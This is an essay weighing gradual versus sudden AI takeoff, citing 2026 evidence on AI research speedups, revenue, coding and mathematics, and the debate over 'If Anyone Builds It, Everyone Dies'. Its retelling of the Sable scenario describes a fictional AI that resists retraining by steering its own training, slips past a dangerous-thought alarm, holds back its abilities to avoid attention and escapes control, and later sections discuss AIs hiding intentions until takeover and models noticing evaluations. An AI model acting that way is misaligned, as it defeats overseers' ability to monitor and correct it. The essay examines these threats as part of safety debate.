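Individual researchers must speed up by more than overall progress does. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons that progress depends both on better methods and on the computing power used in training. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, methods have to improve two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Finding better methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally, progress on methods rises with the square root of labour,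 so labour has to become four to nine times as productive. Because later discoveries are also harder to make, Cotra arrives at a very uncertain estimate of about 10 times. Anthropic's staff informally report about 12 times.

Other estimates are much lower, though they measure different things. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), of METR, concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output, if the code was as good as before, but some colleagues disagreed. Respondents to a METR survey (2026) thought AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026, and they expected 2.5 times in March 2027.

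So far the acceleration looks more like the gradual picture. A moderate speedup in research has come before any radical one, and people still do part of the work. But this does not rule out the runaway picture, because growth with k above 1 can also start slowly. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating further.

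Christiano seems to have been right that one firm's improvements could help another, but Anthropic is keeping its improvements secret, so it could still pull ahead. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, explaining that the information could accelerate other developers.

### Revenue, budgets and methods

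Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) puts Anthropic's revenue for that quarter at $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. OpenAI reportedly took in another $10 billion (The Next Web, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, 2026). At that rate, the two companies would take in about $108 billion a year.

Revenue can understate or overstate the value AI produces, because a customer may gain far more than the subscription costs or may pay for a tool that is of little use. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, thinks the price is more likely to be below the value, because competition from free models keeps prices down. If customers gain twice what they pay, these two companies alone produce over $200 billion of value a year, enough for the lower end of Christiano's forecast. His median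 of $1 trillion would require customers to gain about nine times what they pay. So the lower figure is plausible, and the median remains untested.

Large sales before any runaway favour the gradual picture, in which AI becomes useful in many fields at about the same time. Revenue has also grown fairly smoothly, though steeply. Todd found that the leading companies' combined revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised eightfold rate in early 2026. Growth later slowed, with Anthropic's third-quarter revenue 47% higher than the previous quarter's, or a little under fivefold annualised. But $108 billion is about a thousandth of world output, so these sales do not contradict Yudkowsky's expectation that the economy will stay on trend until the end.

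Christiano was clearly right about the size of the laboratories. Anthropic's filing lists about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. This is strong evidence against Yudkowsky's 2011 picture of a small team in a basement, but much weaker evidence against Soares, who already expected in 2022 that powerful AI would come from huge neural networks.

Nobody outside the companies can yet judge whether most progress has come from steady work. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, found no very large jumps up to August 2025, although companies had greatly expanded reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful answers. The absence of such jumps supports Christiano. For the following year, METR is confident that faster growth in computing power does not explain the acceleration. Better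 data, better designs and teams of models, which are all on Christiano's list, could explain it, but so could a single important innovation that Anthropic has not disclosed.

### Programming

Soares's doubt about programming has fared worst. One measure of progress is the time horizon, the human working time required for tasks that an AI completes 50% of the time. Greenblatt found that the horizon on METR's tasks had historically doubled about every 210 days, then about every 185 days in 2024 and every 135 days in 2025. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, put the doubling time at four to four and a half months. Progress had been faster than they expected, but they said newer models were continuing the fast trend that began in 2024.

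In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), the software developer Jarred Sumner described how Claude, supervised by one engineer, translated about 535,000 lines of code from one programming language to another in eleven days. The project is close to what Soares thought language models could not do. It also supports Christiano's expectation that AI would program much as people do, with human tools and supervision, rather than through a new sense for code.

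This example does not completely refute Soares, because an engineer supervised the work and the old program already defined what the new one should do. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* draws a similar distinction. It forecasts that by the end of 2026, AI will succeed half the time on programming tasks that would take a person years or even decades, provided the results are easy to check and the tasks need few new ideas. It expects 90% reliability only on tasks that would take a person hours or days. Designing and running a new service like Twitter without human help would be a harder test. Still, coding tools have improved fairly steadily from Copilot in 2022 to tools that can handle projects of this size, and Soares had said that such steady progress would surprise him.

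### Sudden results on a benchmark and in mathematics

Scores rose much more abruptly on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test made of environments that people can solve. The best models scored under 1% when the ARC Prize Foundation introduced the test in March, in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results that Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

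This result is consistent with both views. A test with many tasks of similar difficulty can go from near zero to near full marks while the underlying skill rises smoothly. The difference of almost 30 points between the setups shows that the software around the model also matters. Christiano had also limited his forecast of smooth trends to economically important work, and solving puzzles like these has little economic value. Even so, the result suggests that a score near zero is weak evidence that an ability is years away.

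Soares's best evidence comes from mathematics. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), the LessWrong user djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as solved within six months, an annual rate sixteen times the previous record of four in a year. In November the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof, found with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. The community behind Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). In *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), Mowshowitz reports that the company gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. The model solved or made progress on 372 of them.

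Solved problems can also arrive in a burst while ability rises smoothly. A mathematician may fall just short of proving many theorems, and a small gain in ability may then put them all within reach at once. Christiano's exception for private projects applies here too, because outsiders cannot see what earlier unreleased models could do. But Yudkowsky described this gap between ability and effect in 2021, and people who had watched only the number of solved problems would have had little warning. The results therefore favour Soares and Yudkowsky on how suddenly the effects of AI can appear, though they do not show that its underlying ability jumped.

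Neither mathematics nor coding has tested the central claim of the runaway picture, that progress keeps accelerating after people stop taking part in the research. Lifland and colleagues now expect this test in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. They think AI will probably become good enough that year that a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Cotra's simplest extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. That would not clearly refute Christiano, who had allowed for a transition within months, but a takeoff within weeks driven by one small team would.

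## Whether the case for catastrophe needs a sudden jump

In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for general readers. They argue that nobody knows how to give an AI the goals its makers intend, so a superintelligence, an AI far better than people at every mental task, would end up with goals of its own and kill everyone in pursuing them. They want an international halt to work on more powerful AI. MIRI had written about RSI for about two decades, but the book contains very little about it. Soares had said in 2022 that his view did not depend on RSI, and critics of the book asked whether the rest of its argument works without it.

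Clara Collier (2025), in her Asterisk review *More Was Possible*, thought the case for catastrophe could not stand without a sudden jump. She first complained that Yudkowsky and Soares barely mentioned the intelligence explosion on which everything else in their book depended. She later replaced "intelligence explosion" with "fast takeoff", meaning a rapid rise from below human ability to above it at most or all mental tasks. She added that Yudkowsky denied relying on one.

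Yudkowsky and Soares write that humanity has only one shot at aligning a superintelligence, and that engineers rarely solve a hard problem without learning from failures. Collier objected that this assumes present AIs are too different from a superintelligence for people to learn anything about it from them. She expected people to get more than one try if progress is continuous, even if it is fast. She also pointed out that AI had already spent years between the level of a village idiot and that of Einstein, though Yudkowsky had once predicted that it would spend almost no time there.

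Max Harms, who works at MIRI, replied in *Contra Collier on IABIED* (2025). He thought most of the book's central points had nothing to do with speed, including the claims that AI minds are alien and that almost any AI will want power. He said Yudkowsky and Soares had deliberately told a story about an AI that cannot improve itself much and becomes vastly superintelligent only after people have lost control. Harms also denied that continuous progress has to be slow. In the scenario *AI 2027*, forecasters extended existing trends and arrived at an intelligence explosion within a few years.

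He compared superintelligence to an asteroid that people detect too late to try deflecting twice. Even if they know a great deal about spacecraft, they get only one attempt, because a miss kills everyone. Similarly, people may learn something from a weaker AI that tries to take over and fails, but they gain no experience with an AI that can succeed.

Collier replied in the comments that she should have been more careful and withdrew the claim about FOOM. She still held that the argument needs a "pretty radical discontinuity" between the first AGI and the systems before it. She would have accepted that superintelligence carries an unacceptably high risk, but she thought the book was trying to show that no current plan could work. Harms agreed that the book does not prove this, though he had not read it as an attempt at proof.

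### Three claims about what the argument needs

Three different claims get mixed together in this exchange:

- Catastrophe requires RSI.
- Catastrophe requires a sharp jump in general ability, whatever causes it.
- Catastrophe requires only that the lessons people learn from weaker AIs fail to carry over to AIs able to take over, however gradually those arrive.

Nobody in the exchange ended up defending the claim that catastrophe requires RSI, although RSI can make catastrophe more likely. Yudkowsky and Soares reject the claim in *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, a page of the book's online supplement, though they think rapid self-improvement "decently likely". Salib (2026) also rejects it, but argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* that most AIs able to improve themselves would have good reason not to, because an improved AI would threaten the original much as a superintelligence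 threatens people. Salib thinks this should lower estimates of existential risk, but warns that AI could cause a catastrophe in many other ways.

Collier thinks the case for catastrophe needs a sharp jump, at least to support the book's near-certain conclusion. Yudkowsky and Soares disagree. They say AI only has to keep getting better at predicting and steering the world until it surpasses people, and "it doesn't matter much whether that happens quickly or slowly". In *What if AI is developed only slowly*, another page of the supplement, they predict that power would pass to AIs gradually until some group of them could take the planet's resources for itself. They say they are predicting the endpoint rather than the path.

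They do think sudden effects are a reason to act early. A smooth rise in AI's ability could have abrupt results, much as a uranium pile starts to run away once k gradually rises past 1. People who wait to act until AI is slightly better than they are at everything may therefore have little time left.

This is a weaker premise than the one Soares used for the sharp left turn, in which ability jumps and alignment fails at the same moment. He and Yudkowsky still expect the failure but now treat the jump as optional. Their argument therefore depends mostly on the claim about lessons carrying over, which is hard to judge separately in the story they tell.

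### Sable's sixteen hours

In the story, a company called Galvanic trains an AI named Sable. *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by AI in Context, who made a video retelling, lists many of the story's details. Sable has a long-term memory. It reasons mostly in lists of 16,384 numbers instead of words, and it performs better the more machines it runs on, which Galvanic's scientists call parallel scaling. They leave it working on mathematics problems overnight for sixteen hours, using 200,000 chips. At a hundred lists per second on each chip, it produces over a trillion lists. If each list were equivalent to one English word, a person would need about fourteen thousand years to think them all.

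Galvanic has trained Sable not to escape, using half a dozen methods that worked on earlier models. During the night, Sable's thoughts about how to think change its concepts so much that an alarm for dangerous thoughts does not go off. Sable knows that the next day's training will strengthen whatever thinking helped it solve problems, so it repeats the thoughts it wants later copies to have while solving a few problems. It could prove the Riemann hypothesis, but holds back to avoid attention.

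Collier considers this a jump because no earlier model in the book could deliberately steer its own training, and because Sable develops a way of thinking that its makers did not foresee and cannot read. A LessWrong commenter disputed most of this. The commenter pointed out that Yudkowsky and Soares write that models had thought about avoiding retraining as early as 2024, and that Galvanic's engineers, not Sable, had introduced reasoning in numbers. The commenter also thought three large technical advances in one generation were normal, citing GPT-5, which differed from GPT-4 in its use of outside tools, its training to reason through problems and its use of AI-generated training data.

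The commenter conceded that Sable's success in steering its own training was probably new. But in any story where AI takes over, however gradually, some AI has to be the first whose plan works. Readers can therefore agree on every event in the story and still disagree about whether it contains a jump. Earlier models also wanted to avoid retraining, and Sable was the first to succeed, but neither fact shows how much more capable Sable is than they were.

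The story seems fairly discontinuous. In *Why do I think the story involves a lot of discontinuity*, a reader expected a company to build a weak version of parallel scaling before it built one that worked very well. Galvanic also does little to measure Sable's abilities, and no other AI does anything important. Even the commenter who defended the story expected reality to be somewhat more continuous.

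Yudkowsky and Soares write in *Resources for Part II* that the scenario "isn't a prediction". In *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?*, they say they chose an especially slow version, since Sable might plausibly have improved itself straight to superintelligence. A better test of their argument is an alternative they sketch in *Why did you pick this setup?*. In that version, AI spreads gradually through the economy without any breakthrough, often pursuing aims that nobody quite intended, and people find patches that mostly work. Then, on an ordinary day, the AIs become able to push humanity aside if they act together. A full story along these lines would have answered Collier more directly, because they would have had to explain why years of patching had taught people too little.

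In the story, the ability to prove the Riemann hypothesis comes together with the ability to outwit the company. Collier doubted that technical skill, long-term planning and a desire for power would all arrive together. The real proof, which Alpöge and Claude produced and the Lean community certified in November 2026, gives her some support, because Claude's skill at mathematics came without any known attempt to take over. The support is weak because Alpöge guided the approach until near the end, according to Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), and because Sable might have behaved just as helpfully if it had wanted to build trust.

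### Whether there is only one chance

Matthew Barnett, commenting on Harms's post, argued that the "only one chance" premise depends on a rapid local takeoff, in which a single project quickly becomes able to overpower the rest of the world. Without such a takeoff, he said, companies can release imperfect AIs, see what goes wrong and correct the next version. His example was Sydney, the persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which became hostile to some users in 2023, behavior that was rare in later models.

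Barnett also doubted that there would be a single AI that people had to get right. If parents gradually adopted genetic engineering, their descendants might become far more capable than ordinary humans and come to hold most of the wealth and high offices, without there being a particular day when someone built "the superhuman".

A commenter replied that the premise applies to the first attempt at which a failure would make people lose control, whether it involves one AI or many. Someone who rejects the premise has to believe that society could contain every failure. Someone could also accept that a critical attempt will come but hope that earlier AIs will have made people much better at alignment by then. Another commenter warned that people might not notice when a gradual transition passed the point of no return. By 2025 people were citing the share of stock-market value that depended on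 AI as an argument against banning further development, which would have made little sense five years earlier.

Collier added that an AI's ability to take over depends on the world as well as on the AI. She expected a wide range of capability at which AIs surpass human experts but cannot defeat humanity, partly because people will have other AIs to help them. Biologists told her that the bioengineering in MIRI's scenarios would probably need many slow experiments. Lawfare's reviewer also wrote that Yudkowsky and Soares leave questions unsettled, including what happens before the first superhuman AI.

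Yudkowsky and Soares make their strongest argument in a part of the supplement that a commenter reproduced under *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They imagine someone who is thinking of making a colleague, Bob, the dictator of a country, and who first tests him as mock dictator of a town. Bob knows that the townspeople can still throw him out, so his good behaviour is little evidence of what he would do with an army. In the same way, an AI that cannot take over has little reason to try. Researchers can simulate the opportunity, but they then rely on an untested theory of how the AI's mind will respond to the real thing. This difference between the test and the real opportunity will remain even if progress is perfectly smooth.

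An alignment researcher objected in the same discussion that there will be many Bobs, who will start as interns and then become managers, mayors and provincial governors. They would have to hide their intentions perfectly while still making mistakes at everything else. The researcher thought it much more likely that people would see increasingly large failures, and that if people lost in the end, they would have "had many shots and missed them all". The researcher did not believe that an alignment method could work one day and fail completely after a single sixteen-hour run. A commenter replied that many training methods work at a small scale and fail at a larger one.

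Another participant pointed out that a change of conditions need not matter. A machine built in America, for example, usually works in Australia. The two sides disagree about whether an AI's alignment would also keep working under new conditions, and the fact that conditions will change does not settle this.

Gradual progress helps most with failures that AIs show at every level of ability, such as cheating on programming tests, and least with an AI that behaves well only because it cannot yet take over. Such an AI might still reveal itself by trying early, because if it expects more powerful rivals soon, even a 10% chance of success may seem worth taking. But slower progress alone would not expose an AI that is willing to wait.

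The pace still matters, because a sharp jump leaves people less time to learn and makes old lessons less likely to apply. A commenter quoted the philosopher Will MacAskill, who expects each generation of AI to help align the next. That plan requires small steps and AI helpers that people can trust. The same passage quotes Christiano's objection that Yudkowsky confuses the idea that people must succeed on the first critical try with the idea that earlier failures can teach them nothing. Christiano accepts only the first. Harms takes nearly the same position, since he thinks work on present AIs is useful but insufficient. They therefore disagree about how much the earlier lessons will help, which is harder to settle than whether progress will be smooth.

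### Evidence from current systems

*Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (METR, October 2026) bears on whether we can infer much about later AIs from good behaviour in present ones. It examined Anthropic's claim that misalignment in its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm as of July. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. METR was not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

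This supports Yudkowsky and Soares on one point. If the models are safe mainly because their abilities are limited, their safety so far cannot show that alignment training will hold once those limits are gone. But this does not show that the training would fail. METR also called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Outsiders thus found weaknesses in a company's safety case before a disaster, which is how gradualists hope people will learn.

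In tests for *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute found that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Bob's good behaviour is weak evidence because he knows that people are watching, and the same concern applies to the model. However, an AI may consider the possibility of a test without concluding that it is in one, and may behave equally well either way. The figure also does not show whether the model can tell tests from real work, since it might consider that possibility just as often in ordinary use.
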